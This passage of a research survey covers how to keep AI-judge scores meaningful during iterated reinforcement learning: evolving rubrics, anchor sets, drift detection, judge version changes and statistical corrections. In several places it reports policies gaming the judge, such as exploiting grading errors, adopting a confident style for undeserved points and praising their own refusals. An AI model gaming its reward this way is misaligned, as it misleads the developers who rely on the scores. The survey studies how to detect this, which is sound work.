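| | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Start of reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed doctors' criteria | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
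| Moving criteria with the anchor | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| Moving criteria without it | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the anchor, the policy improved on the kind of question it had trained on and got worse on the other two tests. Changing the criteria probably wasn't the main reason for those losses, because the policy trained on doctors' fixed criteria lost about as much. Training with both new criteria and an anchor worked best. But the researchers ran each experiment only once, and its advantage over fixed criteria on HealthBench shrank from 9 points to 4 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

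RACE has no outside anchor. It tests each new rubric on a stored pair of answers and rewards it for agreeing with the old rubric about which is better:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{new gap}}{\max(\text{old gap},\ 0.05)}, \quad \text{limited to between } -1 \text{ and } 1$$

The gap is the score of the answer the old rubric preferred minus the score of the other one. If the old rubric gave 0.90 and 0.88 and the new one gives 0.90 and 0.70, the new rubric gets the maximum reward of 1. If it reverses the order by the same margin, it gets −1. This stops new criteria from reversing the old standard, but it also preserves the old rubric's mistakes. A lead of 0.02 may be due to chance, and the new rubric is rewarded for turning it into a clear preference.

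These mistakes don't seem to have dominated. RewardBench 2 is a test where the better answers are known. With a small judge model of 1.7 billion parameters, RACE's rubrics scored 49.2% on it, compared with 46.0% for *EvoLM* (2026), an earlier method that alternates between training the policy and the rubric writer on a fixed schedule. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the scores were 65.7% and 63.4%.

The criteria in these two methods became more specific, which isn't quite the same as becoming harder. In *EvoLM*, the share of criteria that were only short labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, while the share that included a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. One problem in the RACE experiments is to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. One of EvoLM's criteria was to give the correct value, whereas RACE's rubric specified 144 square units.

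The specific version helps a weak judge, which only has to look for the number, but it also makes the judge depend on the rubric writer's arithmetic. In RACE, the same model writes the rubrics and the answers, so it may make the same mistake in both, and the judge would then reward a wrong answer for matching the rubric.

RARE and DR Tulu rely mainly on a stronger model to write sensible criteria. In RARE, asking GPT-5.4 to describe faults it had seen in the scripts gained 3.8 points over fixed criteria, while asking for desirable qualities gained 2.0. The fault criteria also stayed useful for longer. When the same requests came up again later in training, all eight scripts got full marks on 24.5% of the fault criteria, compared with 34.1% of the others.

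### Did the policies really improve?

A higher score under the changing criteria wouldn't show that the policy had improved. These studies all measured their results another way, but that measure wasn't always independent of the training.

| Study | Reported gain | Outside the training loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Average on four research tests rose from 53.9 to 65.6 | Yes: fixed criteria that people wrote or checked |
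| *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* | Better results on maths problems than from rewarding correct answers alone | Yes: checked answers |
| Ding and colleagues | 36.6 on HealthBench, against 27.8 with fixed criteria | Partly: doctors' criteria, but the same judge as in training |
| Tian and colleagues | 75.8 for scripts, against 72.0 with fixed criteria | Partly: fixed metrics, but GPT-5.4 graded them and also wrote the training criteria |
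| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | Average of 73.0 on eight tests, against 71.3 for EvoLM | Yes: known answers and program tests |

The first result is the largest, but it compares the model before and after reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the criteria. Changing the criteria can also make the results worse. When Tian and colleagues adapted the DR Tulu method to video scripts, it scored 70.4, compared with 72.0 for fixed criteria. This isn't a fair test of the original method, because script writing involves no web search to supply new facts for the criteria.

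The gain from RACE is small, and more than half of it comes from two of the eight tests. The other methods' scores come from earlier reports rather than new runs.

Tian and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether revising the rubric helps. In this experiment, all requests for one type of video shared a rubric, which GPT-5.4 revised from time to time. At the first revision for each of three types, the researchers split the training run in two. Both copies started from the same model and saw the same data in the same order, but one kept the old rubric and the other used the revised one. Every five steps, GPT-5.4 graded both copies' scripts on twelve fixed metrics.

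The copy with the revised rubric was ahead by 0.12 points on a 100-point scale after five steps and by 0.79 after 20. The two copies were otherwise identical, so the revision is the most likely cause. But the effect is small, and there was only one pair of runs for each video type, so chance could have contributed. GPT-5.4 may also have given higher scores to scripts that followed its own revised rubric.

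Human judgements support the larger gain from RARE's main method, which revises the rubric separately for each request. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them. The majority preferred the script from the moving criteria in 38 pairs and the one from fixed criteria in 13, and the other nine had no clear winner. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no part in the training, also preferred the moving criteria. The gains were much smaller on two general writing tests with other AI judges, at 0.08 on a ten-point scale and 0.11 on a five-point scale.

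The twelve metrics are probably a poor guide to general writing ability, because they rank the trained 4-billion-parameter model well above Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 75.8 against 67.4. But the students' verdicts make it unlikely that RARE's gain over fixed criteria came only from GPT-5.4's preferences.

### Separate criteria for training and measurement

A developer can use both moving and fixed criteria. The moving set can go in the reward, because training needs criteria that distinguish between the outputs the policy is writing now. The developer can keep the fixed set out of the reward, as Tian and colleagues did with their twelve metrics, and use it to measure progress, which requires criteria that stay the same from the first round to the last.

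Chen, Han and colleagues propose a related design, in which broad criteria such as factual accuracy and safety stay fixed while detailed ones change. DR Tulu similarly has some permanent criteria. These help keep the policy from losing basic skills, but they are a poor measure of progress because they are still part of the reward, and the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors on them.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example also had a fixed set of criteria that played no part in training.

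| | Training criteria | Fixed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Round 5, old training criteria | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Round 5, new training criteria | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Round 8, new training criteria | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The fixed criteria show real progress up to round five, and they show that the drop to 0.50 came only from the harder training criteria. Over the next three rounds, the training score rose by 0.30 but the fixed score didn't rise, so it's unclear whether the policy kept improving. The new criteria may reward a real quality that the fixed set doesn't cover, or they may reward something useless, and someone has to read the outputs to find out which.

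The fixed criteria should be demanding from the start, so they don't saturate after a few rounds. A model other than the training judge should grade outputs against them, and preferably people should check a sample. The developer can also keep a list of criteria dropped from training and occasionally grade new outputs on them, to see whether the policy still meets them.

The team also has to be careful about using the fixed score to choose a rubric. If it tries 20 revised rubrics and keeps the one with the highest fixed score, it is selecting partly for errors in that score, even though the policy never trains on it. The team can avoid this by keeping a second fixed set only for the final comparison.

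## How can one tell whether the policy improved or the judge changed?

Fixed criteria measure progress fairly only if the judge applies them the same way in every round. When a score rises, a developer can have the judge regrade old outputs to check whether it has changed, and collect human labels for new outputs to check whether it is making more errors. Because the tests use different outputs, a judge can pass one and still fail the other.

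### Old outputs and new labels

In the anchor test, the current judge grades the anchor set again, and the developer compares the results with the first-round grades. Any difference beyond random variation comes from the judge, its prompt or the software around it.

In the label test, people grade a sample of the newest outputs without knowing which training round they came from or how the judge scored them. The developer then subtracts the people's average score from the judge's. If this gap was 0.2 points in the first round and is 0.9 now, the judge's scores have risen by 0.7 points more than quality has.

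| | Gap on new outputs unchanged | Gap on new outputs larger |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor grades unchanged | Scores have kept their meaning, so the rise is real improvement | Growing judge error |
| Anchor grades changed | Judge change that doesn't affect the new outputs, or that growing judge error cancels out | Judge change, perhaps with growing judge error as well |

Changes in the judge and the policy are easy to miss when they cancel out. Suppose a new judge version scores every output half a point lower, while the policy has learned a confident style that earns it an undeserved half point. The gap on new outputs stays the same, and the only sign of a change is that the anchors' scores fall by half a point.

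When both results change, subtracting the shift on the anchors from the growth in the gap gives how much the new judge's error grew, not the old judge's. In the earlier example with two judges, the new judge's error grew by 1.0 points and the old judge's by 0.5. To find the second figure, the developer also needs the old judge's grades for the new outputs.

Human labels measure improvement directly, but the judge is still useful because people can usually grade only a few hundred outputs per round, while the judge grades many thousands. If the difference between the judge's score and a person's has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 200 labels per round give the change in the average gap between their scores a standard error of 0.15 points. An increase of 0.5 points would stand out. With 50 labels per round, the standard error is 0.3 points, and the same increase could easily be chance.

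Labeling a random sample of outputs shows the judge's average error. The developer should also collect labels for some of the highest-scoring outputs, because those have the most influence on training and the judge is most likely to overrate them.

### Betting on a change in the judge

Grading the anchors once between rounds is enough if the judge can change only then. A judge on another company's servers can change at any time. Li's *Who Drifted* describes a method for this case, which grades one anchor after every few ordinary outputs and keeps a running total of the evidence that the judge has changed.

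For each anchor and each criterion, the method calculates an anchor gap:

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

Here $y$ is the current judge's score and $h$ is the frozen human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is 0.5 if they agree, higher if the judge is more generous and lower if it is harsher. Before monitoring starts, the original judge grades the whole anchor set, and its average gap becomes the baseline $g_0$. A judge that was always too generous therefore triggers an alarm only if its generosity changes.

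The evidence works like a gambler's money. The gambler starts with $1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. Each new anchor multiplies the money by

$$1 + \lambda(g_0 - g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, $g$ averages $g_0$, so the bet is fair and the gambler can't expect to profit. If the judge has become harsher, $g$ tends to fall below $g_0$ and the money grows. A second gambler bets that the judge has become more lenient, with the sign reversed. Every criterion has its own pair of gamblers.

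The method raises an alarm when any gambler's money reaches

$$\frac{2R}{\alpha}$$

where $R$ is the number of criteria and $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With five criteria and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 10 divided by 0.05, or 200. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200, however long the game lasts. There are ten gamblers, so the chance that any of them ever raises a false alarm is at most 10 in 200, which is 5%.

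Suppose the judge becomes harsher by 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. The gap falls by 0.05, and with a bet of $\lambda = 1$, each anchor multiplies the evidence by about 1.05. The number of gradings needed to reach 200 is

$$\frac{\ln 200}{\ln 1.05} \approx 109$$

With one anchor after every five ordinary outputs, the judge would grade about 545 ordinary outputs and 109 anchors before the alarm. Random variation in the multiplier delays the alarm. If the multiplier alternated between 1.15 and 0.95, it would still average 1.05, but the alarm would take about 120 anchors.

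Unlike with an ordinary statistical test, the developer can check the evidence after every anchor. Li compared the method with the common practice of repeating a z-test on a rolling window of recent anchors whenever a new grade arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 27 independent tests would have a 75% chance of at least one. Overlapping windows aren't independent, but in Li's experiment the rolling test also raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. In 16 of 60 runs with a real change, the rolling test raised an alarm before the change happened. The betting method raised false alarms on 3% of the unchanged streams.

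The same problem affects a developer who tests the anchors only once per round. Ten rounds of independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A simple remedy is to test at the 0.5% level each time.

Li's guarantee also depends on an exact baseline, which the experiments had because they reused stored scores. A live judge scores the same anchor slightly differently each time, so the measured baseline will be a little off, and over a long enough stream that error could build up and trigger a false alarm. Grading each anchor several times at the start would reduce the risk.

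### Deciding what to blame

Li's system also monitors the quality of the outputs. A cheap judge grades all of them, a stronger judge grades a sample, and a second betting process tests for a fall in quality. When that process raises an alarm, either the outputs have become worse or the stronger judge has become harsher.

The rule for assigning blame compares the times of the two alarms:

- If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within a set number of outputs after the quality alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed.
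- If the quality alarm comes and the anchors stay quiet through that waiting period, the verdict is that the system being graded got worse.
- If neither process raises an alarm, the verdict is no drift.

The waiting period is necessary because a harsher judge affects both processes, and the quality alarm sometimes goes off first. A longer wait delays any finding that the system is at fault, but it allows more time to detect from the anchors that the judge was responsible.

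Li tested the rule on 1,498 chatbot answers that people had rated on five criteria. In each run, the change came after 300 of 1,200 outputs, and the judge graded one of 200 anchors after every five outputs. The error rate was 10%, so the anchor threshold was 100.

The first change was a silent model swap, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the average score on four of the five criteria by 0.02 to 0.07. The method detected it in 60 of 60 runs, typically after about 500 outputs. Li's comparison with other detectors gives a detection rate of 97% for the same change, probably because two alarms came too early. With only 50 anchors and one grading every 20 outputs, the method detected the swap in just 4 of 60 runs.

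The quality monitor detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge could never have led it to identify the system as the cause. A stricter prompt was the harder test because it lowered scores on four of the five criteria by 0.04 to 0.15. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs and wrongly attributed it to the system in the other 10. With a period of 50 outputs, it made that error in 29 runs. On a second dataset of summaries, the stricter prompt had a larger effect, and all 120 attributions were correct with the longer waiting period. However, the method detected the silent swap in only 50 of 60 runs on that dataset.

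In half of the 120 runs, the outputs had also become worse. Li counts "judge" as the right verdict in those runs, since a changed judge can't provide trustworthy evidence about anything else. A developer who gets this verdict still has to find out whether the outputs changed.

In iterated training, developers usually worry more about a false rise in scores than a false fall. The anchor process already detects changes in both directions, but the quality monitor would have to check for rises too. Even then, a rise wouldn't necessarily be real if the anchor process detected no change, because the policy could be exploiting an unchanged judge.

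### What a new version of a judge can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways a new judge version can differ from the old one. Its scores may all move up or down, it may rank outputs in a different order, or it may stop distinguishing between them. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score machine learning research proposals, with 48 as anchors and up to 300 others for comparison. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

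| New version | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

Some of the top 30% would change even if the same version of a judge graded the proposals twice. Switching to the new version increased the share that changed by 12, 35 and 14 percentage points, in the order of the table. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the gap between them, so differences in what they knew don't seem to explain it.

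The Mistral result shows why an average isn't enough. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. It failed to turn that assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same version could still tell good code from bad. Anchors therefore have to come from the task the judge is grading and use exactly the same prompt.

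Zhang and Yang suggest a test of about 200 judge calls, which asks three questions in order:

1. Does one score account for more than half of the grades, or does the judge barely separate sound anchors from flawed ones? If so, don't use the new version.
2. Has the ranking changed more than it does when the same version grades twice? If so, regrade the old outputs with the new version, or keep the old one.
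3. Have more than 10% of the pass-or-fail decisions changed? If so, adjust the scores.

They set the cut-offs after seeing results from the three open models, then tested them on two other pairs. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 and kept largely the same ranking. On the other proposals it was 0.73 standard deviations stricter, so the anchors indicated the right kind of change but understated its size.

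*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined five version changes using 977 Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000. Each change moved the average score by more than chance could explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the judge at each release would have seen the same essays' scores rise and then fall sharply.

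All 12 judges in the study had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Checking only correlation would have missed most of this difference, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. A developer therefore also has to track the average.

Old versions can also become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did partway through the study when its provider restricted access. A developer who wants the old judge's grades for the newest outputs should collect them before switching.

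In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". When a result changes after a judge upgrade, accuracy figures alone can't show whether the new judge is more capable, has different biases or fails on different cases. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases of a judge showed a reliable gain, both for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3. No judge was best on all four datasets. The largest Qwen3 judge, with 32 billion parameters, beat the smallest by 21.5 and 6.3 percentage points on two of them, but fell behind it by 1.0 and 6.5 points on the other two.

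Some apparent judge changes come from the software that reads the verdicts. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But when the program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded "A" and didn't log how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore have come from later verdicts being easier to read. Yang and colleagues recommend storing the raw responses and reporting how many verdicts the program could read. Anchors can also reveal such faults if they pass through the same program.

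### Which outputs belong in the anchor set?

The number of anchors should depend on the smallest change one needs to detect. In Sunkavalli's study, regrading 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. If score changes on individual essays have a standard deviation of 50 points, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 points, so a 19-point shift is hard to tell from chance. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points.

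The anchors also need to cover the full range of quality, because a new version of the judge can be stricter on some outputs and more lenient on others. Among the proposals outside the anchor set, the new Gemma version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the strongest.

This is a serious problem for iterated training if all the anchors come from the first round, because most of them will be weak by the standards of the tenth. A developer who switched to a judge like the new Gemma version would conclude from those anchors that the new judge was stricter, when it was more lenient on the outputs the policy now writes. The developer can avoid this by adding some newly labelled outputs to the anchor set each round and keeping the old ones.

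Sunkavalli found less consistent evidence of the same pattern. Compared with human raters, the judges seemed to score the weakest Portuguese essays too high and the strongest too low. But human scores contain errors, and a very low score is often lower than the essay deserves, so even a fair judge would tend to score that essay higher. Using two independent human raters to remove this effect, Sunkavalli found the pattern in two of four sets of English essays, no clear pattern in one and the reverse in the other.

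Anchors also become less useful when people's standards change. If a company decides that answers should be shorter, its old labels will favor detail it no longer wants. A judge with new instructions to prefer short answers will disagree with those labels, although it is doing what the company now asks. Li suggests relabelling the set from time to time, which starts a new baseline.

### Error rates go out of date

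For a judge that only passes or fails outputs, the label test should measure two rates separately. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, combines them into a measure called Youden's J:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often has a J of 0. If the two rates are known, a standard formula estimates the true share of good outputs from the judge's pass rate:

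$$\text{estimated share} = \frac{\text{pass rate} - (1 - \text{specificity})}{J}$$

Suppose that in round one, a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. If half of the policy's answers are correct, the judge passes 55%, and the formula recovers the true 50%. By round ten, still only half of the answers are correct, but the wrong ones are more convincing and the judge passes 50% of them. The pass rate is now 70%. With the error rates from round one, the formula gives

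$$\frac{0.70 - 0.20}{0.7} \approx 71\%$$

The raw pass rate rises by 15 points and the corrected rate by 21, although the policy did not improve. The correction magnifies the error because it divides by J, and the effect is larger when the judge is poor.

Fiedler found an even larger error when comparing two real models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single pair of error rates could fit both. Estimating the rates separately for each model avoided this statistically significant error, but made the interval too wide to be useful.

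Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between them. If the difference is clearly not zero, a shared correction isn't safe, but a small difference doesn't prove that it is. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the difference in J could have been chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind. In iterated training, the early and late policies correspond to the two models, so one can't trust error rates from the first round in the tenth without new labels.

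### How examiners separate severity from ability

Examination boards face a similar problem whenever average marks rise, because the candidates may have improved or the raters may have become more lenient. A common tool for separating the two is the many-facet Rasch model, which treats ability, difficulty and severity as separate quantities on one scale. Written for a single group of tasks, the formula in Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* is

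$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = B_n - D_i - C_j - F_k$$

The left side compares the probability that a candidate gets score $k$ with the probability of the score just below it. On the right, $B_n$ is the ability of candidate $n$, $D_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$, $C_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, and $F_k$ is the difficulty of reaching score $k$ from the one below. For AI feedback, the candidate could be one of the policy's outputs, the task could be a rubric criterion, and the rater could be a version of the judge.

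Suppose an output has a quality of 1 and the two difficulties are zero. With a lenient judge of severity −0.5, the right side is 1.5, and the output gets the higher of two neighbouring scores 82% of the time. With a strict judge of severity 0.5, the right side is 0.5, and the output gets the higher score 62% of the time. Fitting the model to many such scores gives estimates of the severities and qualities that best explain them.

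A statistical model of the scores can separate a change in the policy from a change in the judge only if something links the rounds. If the old judge grades only old outputs and the new judge grades only new ones, adding 1 to the quality of every new output and 1 to the new judge's severity leaves all the predicted scores the same. A better policy with a stricter judge would therefore produce the same scores as an unchanged policy with an unchanged judge.

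Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* describes the same difficulty for students who each perform only one of five tasks. A high score could mean an able student or an easy task, so the analyst has to assume that all the tasks are equally difficult, or that the groups of students are equally able on average. In iterated training, the developer would similarly have to assume that the judge hasn't changed or that the policy hasn't improved, which is what the developer wants to find out.

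Having more than one judge grade the same outputs links the judges without those assumptions. In an example from ACER's *The Analysis of Rater Effects*, two raters chosen at random from a group of 16 graded each of 8,296 pupils' scripts. Each of the 120 possible pairs of raters shared about 69 scripts on average, so the statistical model could compare everyone. Having every version of the judge grade the same anchor set links the rounds in the same way.

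Raters who take part in more than one round can also link the rounds, but only if their severity stays the same. In *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time*, O'Neill (1999) considers four such raters. If two of them now look more lenient relative to the other two, the data can't show whether the first pair relaxed or the second pair became stricter. O'Neill suggests trusting the raters whose past records were steadier, or using enough common raters that a few who change will stand out.

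A frozen AI judge isn't enough as the common rater, even though its weights can't change. The statistical model assigns each rater one severity for all outputs, so if the frozen judge overrates the newest outputs, the model will count the overrating as higher quality. Adding more AI judges won't help if they all make the same mistakes, so the analysis also needs human labels from the newer rounds.

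### Grading old scripts again

Examination boards can also have the new raters grade some of the old scripts. *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items* (Liao, Wang and Cao, 2019) examines this practice in a teacher licensing test, where written answers made up 30% of the marks and multiple-choice questions the rest. When the testing company reused two old versions of the test, it mixed written answers from more than 500 earlier candidates per version with the new ones, and the new raters scored them all in the same way.

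The new raters' scores lowered the earlier candidates' average total by 0.84 points out of 114 on one version of the test and raised it by 0.72 out of 113 on the other. These shifts are small, but under the test's guideline any shift above half a point counts as large. They also varied with the candidates' ability. The new raters were harsher mainly on average work on the first version and more lenient on weak work on the second.

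The researchers then tested whether the link could instead come from the multiple-choice questions, which a machine can mark the same way every year. For most candidates, the results were within half a point of the full method's, but the errors were larger for the strongest and weakest. Choosing correct answers and writing good ones are related but different skills. For the same reason, steady progress on mathematics problems with checked answers wouldn't prove that a rise in a policy's essay scores was real.

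A developer's choice of which old outputs to regrade can make the judge's standards seem to have shifted when they haven't. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) give an extreme example in which half of any group of answers gets a 1 on regrading and the other half gets a 2, regardless of their original grades. If 90 of the 100 selected answers originally got a 2 and the rest got a 1, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the new raters look stricter. If 80 originally got a 1 and the rest got a 2, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the same raters look more lenient.

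Real raters are more consistent than this, but the effect appears whenever scores depend partly on chance. A developer who built an anchor set from the highest-scoring outputs would be selecting for lucky grades, and the average would probably fall on regrading even if the judge hadn't changed. Donoghue and Sgammato's solution is to score some answers twice on the first occasion, which shows how much scores at each level normally move. With an AI judge, the developer can choose the anchors, discard the scores used to choose them, and have the original judge regrade the whole set for the baseline.

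## What keeps a standard fixed over many rounds of training?

To keep scores comparable across rounds, a developer can compare each round's outputs with the same stored outputs, show the judge scored examples, correct its average score with human labels, recalibrate it, or replace its scores with a program's checks. Most of these measures become less effective as the policy improves, so the developer has to update them, and a careless update can itself shift the standard. Regrading old outputs and collecting new human labels can reveal that the standard has shifted, but they don't prevent this.

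### Comparing every round with the same outputs

A developer can store one answer to each of several hundred test prompts and have the judge compare every new policy's answers with the stored ones. A policy's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of AI judges, predicted that pairwise results would fluctuate less than absolute scores if the judge model changed.

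The choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, had five AI judges compare the answers of 22 models to 750 prompts, in every possible pairing. They then checked how well each judge could have ranked the models by comparing them all with just one of the 22. (They call this model the "anchor", but it has nothing to do with an anchor set.)

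Reference models from the middle of the ranking worked best, and those from the top and bottom worked worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the reference put only about 5 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the full comparison. Using o3, the strongest model, put about 21 pairs in a different order. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3's answer beat every other model's, so comparisons with o3 on those prompts couldn't help rank the other models.

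A policy that keeps improving will eventually turn any reference into a weak one. Chess ratings show how this wears a reference out. On the Elo scale, which is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, a policy that leads the reference by $d$ points wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

The last column below gives the standard error of the measured lead when the judge makes 750 comparisons.

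| Policy's lead | Win rate | Win rate after gaining 100 points | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 13 points |
| 200 | 76% | 85% | 15 points |
| 400 | 91% | 95% | 22 points |
| 800 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 64 points |

When the policy and the reference are evenly matched, a gain of 100 points is obvious. When the policy is already 800 points ahead, the same gain produces about three more wins in 750 comparisons, which could easily be chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also conclude from their rankings that the best reference is close in ability to the models being compared. The reference therefore has to get stronger as the models improve.

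If the developer swaps in a stronger reference, the win rate falls and can no longer be compared directly with earlier ones. Using both references for a round or two makes it possible to convert between them. Suppose the round-five policy beats the old reference 76% of the time and the new one 36% of the time. It is then 200 points above the old reference and 100 below the new one, so the new reference is 300 points above the old. If the round-nine policy beats the new reference 64% of the time, it is 100 points above the new reference and 400 above the old one. The developer can check this estimate by comparing some round-nine answers directly with the old reference, which they should beat about 91% of the time.

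Each replacement adds some error. In this example the link between the references has a standard error of about 20 points, and ten such links would have a combined standard error of about 63 points if their errors were independent. A consistent bias grows faster because it shifts every link in the same direction. If the judge favours long answers and every new reference is longer than the last, each link overstates the progress. The method also assumes that if B beats A and C beats B, then C beats A. AI judges sometimes violate this assumption on individual prompts, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect it to hold well enough on average.

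The long-running reference is for measuring progress over many rounds. To check whether the latest round improved the policy, it is more efficient to compare the new answers directly with the previous round's. Even with the best reference in the study, two models got the same verdict against it on 39% of prompts, and with o3 as the reference, they got the same verdict on 55%. Detecting a small advantage, where one model does better on 55% of the prompts that separate the two, would take about 1,000 prompts with the best reference and almost 1,400 with o3.

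A fixed reference can't stop the policy from exploiting the judge. The policy that learned to praise its own refusals also won most of its comparisons with a fixed reference.

### Scored examples in the prompt

When a judge scores each answer separately, the developer can put examples in its prompt to show what a 4 or an 8 looks like. This only makes the prompt longer. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tested which examples help, using 1,753 questions with four answers each. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 and was counted as right only if it scored the correct answer above the other three.

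Without an example, GPT-5.4 as the judge was right on 71.7% of the questions. Showing it a good answer to another question of the same kind, along with the score, raised this to 72.4%, and showing it a bad answer raised it to 73.8%. An example from a different kind of question also gave 72.4%, so the judge was probably learning how to use the scale in general. These differences are small compared with the margin of error of about two points either way, so the advantage of bad examples is uncertain.

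Averaging eight scores for each answer helped much more, raising accuracy to 81.5%. Also adding a bad example gave 81.7%, practically the same. Examples seem to have reduced random variation in the scores, and averaging had already removed most of it. A one-sentence criterion suited to the kind of question still added about two points.

These results measure how well the judge ranked four answers to one question. If an example had raised all four scores by a point, accuracy would have stayed the same, so the experiment can't show whether examples keep the level of the scores steady from round to round. GPT-5.4 also scored the examples itself. An example meant to fix a standard should be scored by a human, because otherwise it only passes on the judge's existing standard.

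Old examples, like old references, eventually stop helping. If the best example is an 8 from round one and almost every answer in round ten is better, the examples no longer show the judge how to separate a 9 from a 10. Changing the examples changes the judge, so the developer should regrade the anchor set once with the old examples and once with the new ones before switching. The examples should also come from other prompts, never from earlier drafts of the answer being graded.

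### Correcting the average with human labels

Human labels can also correct the judge's average after it has graded everything. The prediction-powered estimate does this by adding the average gap between human and judge on a labelled sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on all outputs} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on the labelled sample}$$

Suppose the judge's average is 8.4 over 5,000 outputs. People label 200 of these, chosen at random, and give them an average of 7.7, while the judge's average on the same 200 is 8.5. The judge overrated the sample by 0.8, so the estimated human average for all 5,000 is 8.4 minus 0.8, or 7.6. This is slightly lower than 7.7 because the judge scored the sample a little higher than the full set.

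If the sample is random, the estimate is correct on average no matter how biased the judge is. A developer who added extra high-scoring outputs to the sample would usually overstate the correction, because the judge is most likely to overrate those. The labels must also come from the current round, since Fiedler found that using error rates measured on another model's answers can make a correction badly wrong.

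Using the judge can make the estimate more precise than human labels alone. If human scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 200 labels has a standard error of 0.14. If the gaps between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, which would take about 350 human labels to match without the judge. But if the judge agrees poorly with people, the gaps can vary more than the human scores do, which makes the corrected estimate less precise than the human average alone. To avoid this, the developer can take a weighted average of the two, giving the corrected estimate less weight when the judge is poor.

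Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many labels this can save. For pass-or-fail grades, let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the policy's answers are (and at least half of the time). A judge that is no better than the policy can therefore at most halve the number of labels a developer needs.

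The saving is often smaller. Suppose a policy answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge misjudges 100 of the answers. The judge is 90% accurate in every row below, but its usefulness depends on which answers it misjudges.

| Judge's 100 mistakes | Judge's pass rate (truth: 90%) | Labels needed to match 400 used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all 100 wrong answers | 100% | 400 |
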